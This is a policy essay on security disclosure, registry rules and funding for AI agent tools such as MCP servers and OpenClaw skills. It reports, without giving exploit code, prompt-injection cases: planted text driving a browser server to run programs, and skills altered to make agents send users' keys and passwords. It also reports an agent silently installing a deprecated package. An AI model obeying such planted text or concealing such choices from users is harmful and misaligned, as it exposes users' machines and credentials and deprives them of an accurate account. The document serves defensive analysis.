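A 90-day wait assumes that a flaw will probably stay secret that long. Anthropic now sees more cases of two parties finding the same bug. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a recent example in which the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in the PHP programming language, and the security company Wiz independently found and reported both of the vulnerabilities involved. An attacker with similar tools could have found them too.

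The browser flaws that Atefi and colleagues studied had roughly a 9% chance of being rediscovered within 80 days. The table extends that rate to other periods and adds a made-up case in which rediscovery happens five times as fast.

| Days kept secret | Chance of rediscovery at the browser rate | At five times the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.5% | 16% |
| 60 | 6.8% | 30% |
| 90 | 10% | 41% |

A shorter deadline cuts this risk, but more flaws become public before anyone has fixed them. Suppose maintainers fix 40 of 100 reported flaws within 30 days and another 20 by day 90. Moving the deadline from 90 days to 30 would expose those 20 unless their maintainers fix them sooner. Under the 90-day deadline, rediscovery between days 30 and 90 would have exposed only one or two of them at the browser rate, or about six at the faster rate. For the shorter deadline to expose fewer of these 20 flaws,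 it would have to get about 19 of them fixed within 30 days at the browser rate, or about 14 at the faster rate.

The calculation overstates the harm of short deadlines because it assumes that attackers will use every published flaw. It also leaves out the 40 flaws that nobody fixes within 90 days. With the shorter deadline, users of the affected tools would learn of the danger 60 days sooner and could uninstall them.

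Some of the vendors that Project Zero consulted had similar worries. They said a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also feared that it would make vendors put Project Zero's reports ahead of more severe ones, and that companies unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero adopted the gradual schedule to address these concerns.

Valsorda goes further and argues that secrecy hardly matters any more, since attackers can ask their own model for the flaws. He says the bottleneck for both sides is now working out which findings are real. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's related argument that AI agents can build a working attack from public clues before the official announcement. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) praises curl for moving its minor flaws into the open and urges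 other projects to do something similar.

Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, a post for Red Hat, disagrees, arguing that AI's speed is no reason to abandon a process built on human trust. The PHP case supports her on serious flaws, since maintainers, researchers and companies such as Cloudflare used the quiet period before disclosure to prepare protections. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since drawn on that experience to write a five-stage plan in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Secrecy is worth keeping when people use it to protect users, but it does little good if nobody reads the report.

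An unpaid maintainer may need seven weeks to fix a single flaw, so a 30-day deadline would often be impossible to meet without help. For small agent tools, 60 days is a sensible default if the maintainer has answered. The programme could shorten this to 30 days when it supplies a tested patch, since the maintainer would then need only about an hour to review it.

### What happens to reports about agent tools

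Padilla's record of disclosure for agent tools is the best available, but it is unfinished. At the time of writing, 19 of the 68 advisories were public and 49 were still under the 90-day embargo, with a batch due for release in October 2026. An advisory became public when the maintainer acknowledged it or the embargo ran out. Padilla produced all 68 in about ten weeks, less than the embargo period, so most of the 19 probably became public because maintainers acknowledged them.

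That makes 28% a rough early measure of response, not a fix rate. Some of the 49 maintainers may already have fixed their flaw, and an advisory can appear without a fix. Padilla describes three of the 19 in detail. All three have fixes, but Padilla may have chosen them because they ended well.

Anthropic's figures cover far more reports, but for widely used open-source software, not agent tools. By 2 November 2026, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported, or 71%, but had patched only 12% of the total. About 1,450 reports had no reply, while roughly 3,000 had a reply but no known patch. For these projects, finding better contacts would help less than supplying people to fix the flaws. Hobbyists' agent tools may differ, because more of them have no maintainer left to reply.

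In November, Anthropic lowered its totals for reported and acknowledged flaws after discovering that many of its findings duplicated one another. It also gives two definitions of "patched". One requires a released fix, while the other requires only that a patch has landed, which could mean that the maintainer has changed the code but not yet released a new version. A programme should record the dates of the reply, the accepted patch and the release separately.

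### When nobody answers

A deadline is supposed to hurry the maintainer and to fix the date on which users learn of the danger. If a tool has no maintainer, nobody can be hurried, and every extra day of secrecy leaves users unaware. A programme should therefore wait less for a silent maintainer than for a slow one:

1. On day 0, send the report privately, or open an issue that asks for a private contact.
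2. On day 7, try other routes, such as the email address on the package or the host of a remote server.
3. On day 15, pass the report to an outside coordinator, an organisation that contacts software makers on finders' behalf, and warn the registry privately. Anthropic will also escalate at 15 days instead of 30.
4. By day 30, publish an advisory that names the affected versions, states what an attacker could do and recommends a replacement. Leave out the attack script.

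The programme should use the last two weeks to arrange protection for users, as the PHP group did. Publishing an unfixed flaw does the most harm when users have no alternative ready.

An advisory is useful even when no patch will come, because security software often identifies a dangerous package only by its CVE number. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, describes a case where those numbers are missing. Glow Labs, a security research group, reviewed transcripts of coding sessions and found that AI agents were installing MCP servers that their owners had retired. When asked for a GitHub server, one agent chose Anthropic's retired example instead of GitHub's own server.

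In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the old name from its training data. In the rest, the user asked for the old package. Glow Labs looked only at sessions where a retired server came up, so the 98% figure doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake. The pattern appeared across models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Since July 2025, npm has recorded over 17.3 million downloads of the retired packages, or about a million a month.

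Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in these servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. Planted text can get it to run other programs, so a user who approved web browsing has in effect approved everything. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope because they had archived the server in May 2025. They said they would consider marking the package as deprecated on npm. As of November 2026, nobody had seen attackers use the flaw.

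A deprecation notice may not help much. In one session, the agent looked up the package, learned that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user. The programme has other options, but they reach different people.

| Option | Who acts | Effect on new installs | Effect on copies in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the old package | Its owner | Safe whichever name the agent picks | Safe if the configuration fetches the latest version |
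| Fork it | Anyone | Safe only if the agent picks the new name | None until the user switches |
| Mark it as deprecated | Its owner | Agents may ignore the notice | Little |
| Delist it | Registry | None if the name comes from the model's memory | None |
| Block it in the client | Maker of each AI application | Stops them in that application | Stops them if the application checks at every start |

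Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, says only a fix by the package's owner protects people who keep using these servers. It also requires the least work from everyone else. One last release of the Puppeteer server would reach users under the name that agents already use, whereas a fork would have to compete with that name. Owners who refuse to maintain a package could at least let a foundation publish one final security release under the old name.

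When the owner does nothing, the next best option is for client applications to block the server. This protects the users of each application that does it, although Cohen objects that blocking works only if every application takes part. If applications with 80% of the users adopt a shared block list, the other 20% are no worse off. Applications should check the list at each start to catch servers installed before the block. They should also allow exceptions, because some people will have good reasons to keep using an old server in a sandbox, but the person, not the agent, must approve them.

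Cohen also suggests that model makers could update what their models know, but he thinks this is unlikely because retraining is expensive. New models will eventually replace the current ones, but their training data may well still include old tutorials that recommend retired servers.

### When the owner says the design is intended

Sometimes the owner answers promptly and denies that there is a flaw. In April 2026, the security company OX Security published a disclosure about how MCP starts local servers. The application reads a launch command from its settings, and the official MCP libraries run that command as written. Some applications let outsiders influence those settings, which lets them run commands on the machine.

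OX argued that many developers had made the same mistake independently, so the fault was in the shared design. One change to the official libraries would protect every application built on them, while separate reports to each project would always miss some. Anthropic declined to change the design. It called the behaviour expected and held developers responsible for checking any outside input they put into a launch command.

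Anthropic has a good point about the definition. A launcher is meant to run commands, so a report that it does so would be out of scope under the rule suggested earlier. The vulnerability is in an application that accepts the command from a stranger. A list of permitted launch programs would help only partly, since the usual ones download and run whichever package they are given.

OX has the better argument about who can most easily prevent the harm. A few library maintainers can make a safer default, whereas thousands of application authors would each have to notice the danger. For instance, the libraries could accept only launch commands that the developer has fixed in advance, unless the developer turns that restriction off. The drawback is that existing applications that let users add servers would need changes.

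The protocol seems to be moving further towards Anthropic's position. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 revision shifts enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines they run. This is the opinion of one engineer who builds agent systems, but if he is right, the same dispute will recur over other parts of the design.

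A deadline can't settle a dispute like this, because the owner sees nothing to fix. A programme can still report each exposed application to its maintainer as a vulnerability, and separately pay for a safer default in the shared libraries, without deciding who is at fault. It should also reserve a fixed reward for reports that lead to a safer default, because a bounty limited to confirmed vulnerabilities may pay nothing to someone who finds a design weakness.

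## Set the rules of the registries

An author who ignores a disclosure deadline usually loses nothing, because the tool stays in the registry and people keep installing it. Registries decide which tools to list, show first, give a badge or remove, so they can make an author's access to users depend on security work without paying anyone.

### What a listing is worth to an author

The two email servers described earlier have listings that look the same, although only one author spent a month on security. If the registry ranks a server with an unfixed serious flaw below its rival, the careless author loses users until she fixes it, and the careful author gains some. The registry needs only one extra field and a sorting rule to do this. The ranking doesn't affect people whose agents install a tool from memory, as in the sessions that Glow Labs reviewed.

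Ranking matters more when the AI application recommends tools. Anthropic runs the Connectors Directory, a catalogue of MCP servers for its Claude products, which can suggest any listed server in a user's chat. The directory ranks entries by usage, which favors tools that already have users and does not reward security.

Usage figures can also be false. In February 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly inflated the download count of his own test skill past 4,000 on ClawHub, the skill marketplace for the AI agent OpenClaw. Lee reports in *The ClawHub Malware Incident* that it became the most downloaded skill on the marketplace and that developers in seven countries ran it.

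If a new rule takes an hour of work per server, authors would have to do about $1.6 million of mostly unpaid work, at $75 an hour, to bring all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry into compliance. A ten-minute rule would require about $270,000 of work. The author of a tool with a handful of users will probably abandon the listing rather than spend a day on compliance, so a registry should apply rules that are quick to follow to everyone and save time-consuming ones for tools that could do great harm.

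### What the registries required in late 2026

The official MCP registry is deliberately permissive. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They keep servers that have bugs or security vulnerabilities, and they warn anyone who copies the data to assume little or no moderation. Model Context Protocol expects AI applications to read from marketplaces that copy the registry and can add their own curation. The registry was still in preview in November 2026.

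Anthropic checks more. It scans each submission automatically and lists it as a "Community" connector by default. It moves some listings to "Verified" after reviewers test what each tool does. Its Software Directory Policy, which also covers skills, requires descriptions that match what a tool does and labels that show whether the tool only reads data or can destroy it. The policy excludes tools that move money.

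ClawHub lets anyone publish, but it runs several scanners on each release and shows the results. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that a label such as Pass, Review or Malicious shows how users should react, while a separate risk level shows how much power the tool has.

| Rule | Official MCP registry | Anthropic's directory | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of name | GitHub account or web domain, and a matching mark in the package | No domain proof, but developers must control the services they connect to | A plugin's prefix must match the publisher's account |
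| Security contact | Not among the documented contents of an entry | Required | Finders go to the publisher or the linked repository |
| Scanning | Left to package stores and marketplaces | Automatic, on submission | Several scanners, with public results |
| Human review | No routine review | A working test of each tool, for some listings | When staff look into reports and holds |
| Grounds for removal | Malware, spam, illegal content, dead servers | Any reason | Breach of marketplace policy |

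None of the three removes a tool simply because it has an unfixed vulnerability, although Anthropic could do so under its terms.

### Proof that a name belongs to its publisher

Someone who lists a tool under a trusted company's name can attract that company's users. The official registry ties each name to an account or domain, and it also checks the package. According to Model Context Protocol, an npm package must contain the server's registry name, so a stranger cannot claim somebody else's package. The software vendor StackOne describes the proof of ownership for each package type as a one-line change, which is a few minutes' work for honest authors.

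ClawHub had a similar rule but did not fully enforce it. In June 2026, Manifold Security found 23 plugins with names beginning with @openclaw or @clawhub that belonged to unrelated accounts. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that all 23 could run code. They made up about 4% of the 557 plugins with an owner's prefix. Manifold, which has an interest in finding threats, read all 23 and reported no malicious code.

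Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* traces the problem to packages already in the catalogue, for which ClawHub had not reserved the official prefixes. HEAL Security reports that by 19 June ClawHub had unlisted all 23 plugins and set up a process for disputed names. Registries should therefore check every existing listing against a new naming rule on the day they adopt it.

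npm lets only an organisation's members publish under its prefix, but it gives out unclaimed prefixes on a first-come basis with no trademark check, as SafeDep's *npm Scope Squatting* notes. A stranger can still register a plausible variation on a vendor's name. Maven Central, the main store for Java packages, requires publishers to prove that they own a domain or a code-hosting account (Sonatype's *Why are namespaces tied to DNS (or repository hosts)?*).

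Proof of domain ownership can expire too. In October 2026, OX Security published a review of 15,465 public MCP server listings from five registries. The listings pointed to 5,095 distinct web hosts. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), OX's article in The Hacker News, reports that 2.3% of the hosts (about 117) no longer resolved. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer would receive requests from every agent still configured to call the old server.

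Six hosts is a small number, and a registry could remove the risk by checking domains daily and suspending a listing when its domain lapses. It could also buy all six domains for at most $72 a year. OX's article promotes the company's full report and a webinar, and its other figures are weaker signs of danger. For example, 15.6% of the hosts were outside the United States, which may matter to a firm with rules on where its data goes but isn't a security flaw. OX also writes that MCP marketplaces have no review, which is close to true of the official registry but not of Anthropic's directory.

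### A security contact that works

Many of the server authors Padilla tried to reach had no security contact. An author can supply one in a minute, and Anthropic already requires verified contact details. Its earlier directory terms more specifically required authors to keep a channel for vulnerability reports from anyone and to investigate them with reasonable care. Anthropic still requires authors to respond promptly to security issues.

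A contact address usually fails because nobody reads it. A registry could test each contact twice a year and label a listing "unattended" if the author does not respond within 30 days. The registry would also learn, before anyone reports a flaw, which tools need a new maintainer. Authors should respond by logging in to the registry as usual, because attackers would soon copy any email that asks them to click a link.

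ClawHub's reporting button is for malicious or misleading listings. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* directs people who find an ordinary vulnerability to the skill's publisher, since ClawHub does not maintain third-party code. That is reasonable when the publisher answers, but when the publisher doesn't, ClawHub could at least accept a private notice and warn users, without fixing the code itself.

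### Logins, publishing and signed builds

An attacker with a maintainer's login can publish a malicious version of a trusted package. npm and PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, have spent years trying to prevent this.

**Two-factor login.** In 2022, npm began requiring maintainers of its most-used packages to give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. PyPI has required one from all its users since January 2024. A stolen password is no longer enough to take over these accounts, but there seems to be no published count of hijacked accounts before and after, so the size of the benefit is unknown. In September 2025, a maintainer of several very popular npm packages, including chalk and debug, gave his password and one-time code to a fake npm site. The attacker published malicious versions, which stayed up for about two hours. Physical security keys resist this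 trick because they work only on the real site. Setup takes an honest author a few minutes and carries some risk of locking herself out.

**Trusted publishing.** Many authors publish through an automated build, which traditionally stores a long-lived upload token that a thief can reuse. With trusted publishing, the build service proves to the registry which project's build it is running, and the registry grants short-lived permission to upload. PyPI introduced this in 2023 and npm in 2025. The official MCP registry also lets authors publish from GitHub without a stored secret.

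Trusted publishing fails if an attacker can change the build. In December 2024, attackers did this to Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, and the project's build published two infected versions. The attackers later published two more with an old token that the project had not cancelled. A registry that introduces trusted publishing should therefore help authors find and cancel their old tokens.

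Some authors still need tokens for the official MCP registry. Model Context Protocol warns that an organisation's token can overwrite every server under its name. If the author stores the token in the ordinary way, anyone who can change the repository can reach it. The strongest protection Model Context Protocol recommends is to have a person approve each release, which takes a minute but is awkward for someone who works alone.

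**Signed builds.** A signed build comes with a tamper-evident record of the repository and process that produced it. Someone who has reviewed the public code can then check that the package came from it. An author who publishes from her own laptop would have to set up an automated build, which might take an afternoon.

A signature proves where code came from, but the code may still be bad. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed his own backdoor. Signing also does little for remote servers, whose operators can run code that differs from their public repository, as OX points out. In Kraishan's census, about 27% of version records listed no package, so signing packages would not cover them.

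### Tool definitions and addresses that change

The official registry does not record tool definitions. Model Context Protocol does not allow changes to a version record after an author publishes it, but the operator of a remote server can change the server's tools at any time without publishing a new version.

Kraishan recommends that the registry keep a version history of tool definitions and publish the differences in a form that AI applications can read. An application could then show the user the changes before using the new definition.

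This need not be much work for authors, because the registry can start a local server in a sandbox, or connect to a remote one, and copy the list it returns. Reading source code is less reliable. Kraishan recovered definitions from only 4,238 of 13,051 repositories. PolicyLayer, a vendor that sells access to risk records on 32,000 servers, connects to live remote servers every hour and rescans them when their tools change, so the method seems workable at scale.

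A dishonest operator can get around this by returning harmless definitions to the registry and different ones to users, so the application should compare what it receives with the registry's copy. Users will also learn to ignore alerts if every corrected typo triggers one. The application should interrupt them only when a tool gains an input, an ability or a new instruction to the model, and leave wording changes to an automated check.

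A change of web address needs a stricter rule. Kraishan suggests treating a move to a different host as a new release that needs the user's consent. The census found 441 such moves in about eleven months, or 40 a month. A registry employee who spent 15 minutes on each could check them all in ten hours a month, for example by asking the owner of the old host to confirm the move. Honest authors would have to plan their moves and ask their users to reconnect.

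According to Anthropic, when a listing in its directory changes address, existing connections keep using the original one, so someone who takes over a listing cannot redirect its current users. The old connection then appears under "Custom", and the directory entry appears as not installed. But users get no explanation of the move, and the old address may later lapse and be taken over by a stranger. A plain message that names both addresses would be better.

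### Pinned versions that still change

Common security advice is to pin a tool, meaning to fix its version so that new code can't arrive unnoticed. But pinning can fail. In *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, Zorz (2026) describes an MCP server that the network security company Corelight ran in its lab. In five weeks, with no change to its configuration, the server ran with 15 different sets of components. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handles encryption.

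The configuration named one exact release of the server. The program that launched it installed that release but ignored the project's lock file, which lists the exact version and fingerprint of every component. So it fetched the newest component versions each time it rebuilt the installation, about every two days. Corelight reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab, and found a similar problem in the recommended installation instructions for 23 of them. The sample is small and Corelight sells security products, but the cause is easy to check in any configuration.

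If attackers hijack a component and the bad version stays up for two hours, a server that rebuilds every 48 hours has about a 4% chance of installing it. Among 1,000 users with the same setup, about 42 would install it. If the launcher refused any version less than a day old, none of them would, but they would also get genuine repairs a day late.

Corelight froze five servers by installing each one once from its lock file and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the servers started 457 times and their components never changed. But when the team froze one community server, 40 of its components were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched, including some that affected security.

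A registry can require each tool to include a lock file and an installation command that uses it. This is a small change for the author at first, but she then has to publish a new release whenever a component gets a security fix. The registry could take over much of that work by building and testing an updated lock file for her to approve. The rule makes sense only for maintained tools, because the lock file would keep an abandoned tool on old components with unfixed flaws.

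Corelight told the maintainers or distributors of all 23 servers about the problem. One company that runs an exchange for AI agents now checks for it in its security reviews, and one vendor is repackaging its server. A registry could get the same result from thousands of authors by adding the check to its submission form.

### Automated scanning

In early February 2026, the security company Bitdefender reported that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed were malicious, and Koi documented 341 malicious skills. ClawHub responded by adding automatic scans. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, then studied the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two stole data from Macs, and two used people's agents to make money for the skills' creators. Another security company had exposed the fifth in March, but ClawHub still offered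 it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

Unit 42 doesn't say how many malicious skills the scanners stopped, so its five cases can't show how well scanning works. Its article also promotes Palo Alto's products, including a tool from Koi. In a separate test in June, a security firm's harmless fake skill passed every scanner the firm tried (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

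A scan at submission also misses skills that turn malicious later. Researchers at Zenity Labs found that attackers had copied existing skills on Vercel's skills.sh and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless at first, but once they had gained users, the attackers added instructions that made agents send them those users' login keys and cloud passwords. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million installs for one family of skills, but the number of people who installed them is unknown. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in reporting such threats, but the case is still a good reason to scan each new version before existing users receive it.

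Scanning usually costs an honest author nothing until it raises a false alarm. How often that happens depends on how common malicious tools are. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious tools and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, and a registry has 20,000 listings:

| Share that is malicious | Caught | Honest tools flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 | 400 | 4% |
| 17% | 3,060 | 332 | 90% |

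If 17% of its tools were malicious, a registry could reasonably block every flagged tool until a person had looked at it. At 0.1%, the same rule would block 22 honest authors for each attacker. Malicious tools are probably rare in the official MCP registry, so the registry should use a single scanner's flag to choose what a person reviews, and block automatically only on stronger evidence, such as an exact match with known malware.

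Scanners can have vulnerabilities too. OpenClaw is rejecting skills that contain compiled Python files until Tencent repairs a flaw in one of the scanners ClawHub uses, so honest authors have to remove such files.

### Human review for powerful tools

A scanner can compare a tool's description with its code, but a person is better at judging whether a calendar tool has any good reason to read the user's password store. Human review is too slow to cover every server. The official registry gained roughly 170 servers a day from May to July 2026, by Bharti's count. At an hour each, reviewing the new listings alone would take more than 20 full-time reviewers. If 5% of new servers can run commands or change important records, one person could review those.

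The registry therefore needs to know what a tool can do before anyone reads it. *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious OpenClaw skills, proposes a permission manifest, in which the author declares what the tool may access. An honest author could write one in perhaps half an hour. The manifest helps most if the AI application enforces it, since a malicious author can leave things out. Even without enforcement, the registry can review any tool whose behaviour in a sandbox differs from its manifest.

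Anthropic's reviewers instead give priority to listings that an automatic assessment rates as highly useful to Claude users, and they test whether each tool works. Anthropic states that this is not a security audit. Reviewers may never see a little-used tool with dangerous permissions. It would be better to order the queue by the programme's coverage score.

A registry can also refuse a whole class of tools, as Anthropic does with those that transfer money. This saves the work of reviewing them, but users can still add a server that offers them by entering its address as a custom connector, which Anthropic has not reviewed. A ban reduces how many people find dangerous tools but leaves those who still use them with less protection.

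### Quarantine and removal

Quarantine stops new installations of a suspect package while somebody investigates. Before PyPI introduced it in August 2024, administrators had to choose between leaving the package available and deleting it before they were sure. By the end of 2024, they had quarantined about 140 reported projects. They restored only one and permanently removed the others.

That record is good, but it comes from reports that administrators had reviewed. A registry that quarantined every tool flagged by a scanner would probably make far more mistakes. A mistaken quarantine loses an honest author users and may break the systems of firms that depend on the tool. The registry should therefore tell the author the reason at once and promise a decision within, say, two working days. ClawHub lets publishers download the scan results for a blocked version so that they can fix it and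 upload a new one.

In the official registry, removal only marks an entry as deleted. The record stays available, and each marketplace that copies the registry decides whether to drop the tool. The Model Context Protocol project expects marketplaces to fetch new data about once an hour, but a marketplace that copies only new entries would miss the deletion. The programme should sign agreements with the largest marketplaces that require them to act on a removal within a day.

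As of May 2026, authors could not delete their servers from the official registry. This rule prevents what happened with postmark-mcp, whose author deleted the package and the evidence with it. But it also prevents honest authors from withdrawing a tool they no longer want anyone to use, so the registry should offer a "retired" status.

Neither quarantine nor removal affects copies that people have already installed. After Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills that Zenity found, users still had to delete their own copies. Anything a registry removes therefore needs to go on the block list proposed earlier for retired servers.

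If a non-malicious tool has an unfixed flaw, a warning is usually better than removal. The registry could show the advisory on the tool's listing and, until the author ships a fix, rank the tool lower and stop recommending it. It should withdraw the tool only if the flaw is severe and nobody is repairing it. The official registry could pass on such warnings and still follow its policy of keeping vulnerable servers, because each marketplace would decide how to act on the warnings.

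### What the rules could do wrong

The most serious objection to reviewing updates before publication is that it delays security fixes. A three-day review of every update would leave users exposed for three more days while attackers study the public code change. The delay should therefore apply only to new listings and to updates that ask for more access. A registry can check other updates automatically, publish them within minutes, and have a person review a sample afterwards. An attacker could still disguise a malicious change as a small fix, but would gain no new permissions.

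Badges can mislead people. Anthropic and OpenClaw both explain in their documentation that a good label is no guarantee, but most users will see a checkmark and never read the documentation. A more accurate badge would state what the reviewers did, for which version and on what date, for example "tools tested for function, version 2.1, 4 November 2026". The registry should remove it as soon as the code, the tool definitions or the address changes. Half of the multi-version servers in the census changed their listings, so many badges would not last long. This would give developers a reason to release less often and more carefully, but also to postpone small security fixes. A server should therefore keep its badge while the registry checks a fix for a published advisory.

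A registry also has power over the developers it lists. Anthropic's directory terms let it remove any software at any time for any reason, and it lists its own connectors beside those of outside developers. A developer whose software is removed can still give users her server's address, but she loses the suggestions and search results that bring in new users. Anthropic has tried to limit the obvious abuses. It charges nothing for a listing, and in April 2026 it said it had one review process for everybody and no preferred connectors. But by November it had a Verified label, for which developers cannot apply.

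A smaller, stricter catalogue is safer but leaves most tools out. UpGuard, which sells software for assessing suppliers' security, counts about 57 servers in GitHub's MCP registry, which lists only official ones, and over 3,500 at Smithery, where 92% are unverified. If every registry copied GitHub, hobbyists' tools would spread through links and forum posts, where no registry could scan or withdraw them.

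I think the best protection against a badly run marketplace is to have several marketplaces that share one record of tools. The official registry already publishes an open interface that others can implement, so an author rejected by one marketplace can list the tool on another and keep her verified name and version history. Marketplaces should also share malware warnings, but each should make its own decisions about quality. Any marketplace that removes a tool should give the author a written reason and let her appeal to someone who did not make the decision. The official registry takes appeals as public GitHub issues, which makes its decisions easy to check. It should also accept private appeals, because an author who contests a finding about an unpatched flaw would otherwise have to describe the flaw publicly.

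## Divide the budget and check that it works

Bounties, audits, repairs and registry checks all compete for the same budget. The next dollar should go where it gets the most vulnerabilities fixed on users' machines, weighted by the harm each could do. The coverage score, which multiplies a tool's users by ratings for its permissions and exposure, can serve as the weight:

value of a fix = tool's score × share of users who receive the fix

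The programme divides this value by the cost of the fix and funds the highest results first. Suppose an easy fix costs $300 in a tool that scores 1,000, a hard one costs $6,000 in a tool that scores 60,000, and 80% of users upgrade in both cases. The easy fix is worth 2.7 points per dollar and the hard one 8, so the programme funds the hard one first. A programme that only counted fixes would spend the same $6,000 on twenty easy ones.

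That mistake is common because teams tend to make the cheap fixes first. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) argues that the remaining flaws are therefore often faults in a product's basic design, which cost a lot to repair and are valuable to attackers. Sistany concedes that the link between repair cost and value to attackers is loose. For example, a memory error in code that reads strangers' files is usually cheap to fix, but attackers prize it.

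### Why the narrowest stage usually comes first

In the first section's five-stage example, maintainers fix 20% of the flaws that reach them, the other four stages each pass 80%, and about 8% of flaws end in safer users. Raising the fix rate to 30% would increase that share to about 12%, while raising any other stage to 90% would increase it to only about 9%. The programme should therefore pay to raise the fix rate unless ten points there cost more than four times as much as ten points at another stage.

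The case is stronger when a stage is already at capacity. If maintainers can repair 20 flaws a month and 30 confirmed ones arrive, paying for more reports only lengthens the queue. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models this situation, and the backlog stays stable only if real flaws arrive more slowly than teams repair them over the long run. Overloaded reviewers also start to leave dangerous flaws waiting behind minor ones.

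Finding vulnerabilities is now rarely the bottleneck. At $5 a scan, with 7.6% of servers flawed, it costs about $66 to find each vulnerable server, while eight hours of triage and repair cost $600. Large projects have the same imbalance. By 2 November 2026, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports through that route. It says it has not yet reported the remaining confirmed bugs because its capacity is limited.

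Getting fixes to users can be as much of a bottleneck as writing them. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) followed 832 vulnerabilities in Java packages from the original fix to the projects that depended on them. For about 82% of the vulnerabilities, a fixed release existed before the vulnerability appeared in the main US database. Yet 85% of the 1,677 observed upgrades came after the vulnerability was listed there. An automatic update service was in place for only 8.5% of the upgrades. Projects that used one took a median of 10.4 days to adopt a fix, compared with 110.6 days for the others. Projects that set up automatic updates are probably better run in other ways too, so the service may not explain the whole gap.

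An older model reaches a similar conclusion. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that if users installed patches five times as fast, the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities would fall by about 25%. Writing patches faster would help much less, because about 80% of vulnerabilities already had a patch on the day they became public. (The brief also reports a 400% fall in exposed computers after 100 days, which is impossible as written and probably means a four- or fivefold reduction.)

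The 80% figure doesn't hold for agent tools. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* covers 53 published MCP vulnerabilities. Maintainers treated 33 as a high priority and mitigated them, gave 8 a low priority, replied about 9 without mitigating them, and ignored 3. These numbers are probably too favourable, because flaws in unmaintained tools are less likely to get a public record. Fixing is likely to be the narrowest stage for most agent tools, though for popular tools with active maintainers it may be delivery.

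### Where other models disagree

Lohn and Jackson's model also supports limiting spending on discovery. Simple automated testing quickly finds most of the flaws it can find, so running it faster clears them sooner. Groups of people keep finding new flaws almost indefinitely, so speeding them up creates a steady stream for defenders to repair. Lohn and Jackson warned that technology that sustains discovery in this way might do more harm than good. Today's AI scanners are probably more like people than like the simple tools of 2022, so the warning applies to them if nobody pays for the repairs.

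Another way to use the money is to limit how far an attacker can move from one compromised system to the next, which Faghani tested in a simulation. Faghani writes in the abstract that this can work better than faster repair in networks built around a few hubs, but the paper's results for such a network suggest the opposite. Doubling repair capacity left a risk score of 0.657, weakening the connections between systems by 60% left 0.828, and doing both left 0.623. Faghani chose the inputs rather than measuring them, so the ranking could change in a real network. For agent tools, a sandbox is the equivalent of weaker connections, and it also protects people whose tools nobody will ever repair.

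The Gordon–Loeb model, a common guide to how much a firm should spend on security in total, compares the cost of security with the expected loss from a breach. According to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2007), the model implies that a firm should generally spend no more than 37% of that loss. The fifty firms from the first section would together lose $100,000 a year to one server's flaws, so they could justify spending up to $37,000, or $740 each. The $20,000 repair is well within that limit.

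The 37% ceiling isn't universal. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructs a case in which the best investment is as high as 50% of the loss. A funder can still use the ceiling to catch a budget that is far too large. The Gordon-Loeb model also implies that the most vulnerable information may be so expensive to protect that the money does more good elsewhere. This is consistent with ranking by gain per dollar and is a reason to withdraw some of the worst tools instead of repairing them.

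### An illustration: keeping up with a growing registry

This example illustrates the calculation and is not a forecast. The official MCP registry listed about 21,600 servers in roughly its first year, or 1,800 a month. If 7.6% of them have a high-severity vulnerability, about 137 new vulnerable servers are added each month, on top of some 1,640 already listed. An Alpha-Omega engineer handles about 47 findings a month, so three engineers could keep up with the new servers. Handling the 1,640 already listed within a year would take three more engineers.

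The least reliable number here is the rate of 47, because it includes rejected reports. If each flaw takes eight hours, an engineer finishes only 20 a month. The table shows both rates and changes one other assumption at a time.

| Change | New flaws a month | Engineers at 47 findings a month | Engineers at 8 hours a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 137 | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| The registry took 11 months, not 12, to reach its size | 150 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
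| Two flaws in each vulnerable server | 274 | 5.8 | 13.7 |
| 64 false alarms a month as well | 137 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| 40% of maintainers never answer | 137 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Growth as fast as in May to July 2026 | 403 | 8.6 | 20.2 |

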